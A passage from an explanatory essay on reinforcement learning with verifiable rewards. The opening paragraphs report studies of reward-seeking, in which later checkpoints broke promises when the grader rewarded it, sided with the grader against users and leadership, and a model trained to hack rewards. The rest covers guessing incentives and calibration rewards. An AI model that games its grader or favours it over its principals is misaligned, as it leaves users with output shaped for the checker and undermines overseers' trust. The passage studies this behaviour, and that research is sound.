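The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint's high rate of breaking the promise was about the same before it had read any documents. The more notable result is that it broke the promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it was able to keep its promises.

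The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral stakes, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and leadership, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. In another experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 points to 86.

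These results come mainly from one run at one company, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, but didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, which could explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

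Theory also gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking as developers add tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments.

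Suppose a run has 100,000 rollouts, split evenly among its environments. With 10 environments, the model can practice a trick that works in only one of them for 10,000 rollouts. With 1,000 environments, it can practice that trick for only 100. Working out what the grader checks could help in all 100,000 rollouts in both cases. Using more environments therefore works well against narrow tricks but may work poorly against reward-seeking. Good general habits, such as careful debugging, could also help in every rollout, so this argument doesn't settle which general strategy the model will learn. The essay *Physics of RL* also argues that reward-seeking needn't develop, even in an infinitely long run.

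### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Some side effects appear even when the verifier is perfect and the policy never cheats. A right-or-wrong reward makes even an unlikely guess pay better than admitting ignorance, which is why Reflection AI gave Beam partial credit for declining to answer. Developers can instead give 0 for declining and subtract a penalty c for a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability p then earns on average

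p − c(1 − p),

which is more than the 0 for declining only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 4 above 80%.

Penalizing wrong answers while letting the model decline can stall learning early in training. With a penalty of 1, a policy that is right 20% of the time earns −0.6 on average by answering, so it learns to decline. Once every rollout in a group declines, GRPO has no learning signal, even if the policy could have learned to solve the question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes this kind of collapse and notes that several other research teams have run into it.

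Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy always answer but also state its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, called the Brier score, is a penalty for misjudged confidence. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
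|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average reward is highest when the policy states its confidence as p, the probability that its answer is right. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the policy should still give the answer most likely to be right.

The balance between the two terms matters. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with an honest 30% confidence, would score −0.31 on average. The policy would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Too much weight on calibration can cause a similar problem. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with the Brier score as its reward declined to answer about 94% of the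 questions in one test.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Before training, they removed some of the needed paragraphs from many of the questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
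|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the calibration term barely reduced accuracy. With the ordinary reward, the errors of 0.37 and 0.46 equal the share of wrong answers, as happens when a model's stated confidence is always 100%. The stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

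The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary RLVR, because that model was never trained to state its confidence. When the researchers trained a second model to predict which of the first model's answers were right, the calibration error fell to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests. A second model could therefore recover much of the missing information afterward, but this requires running two models.
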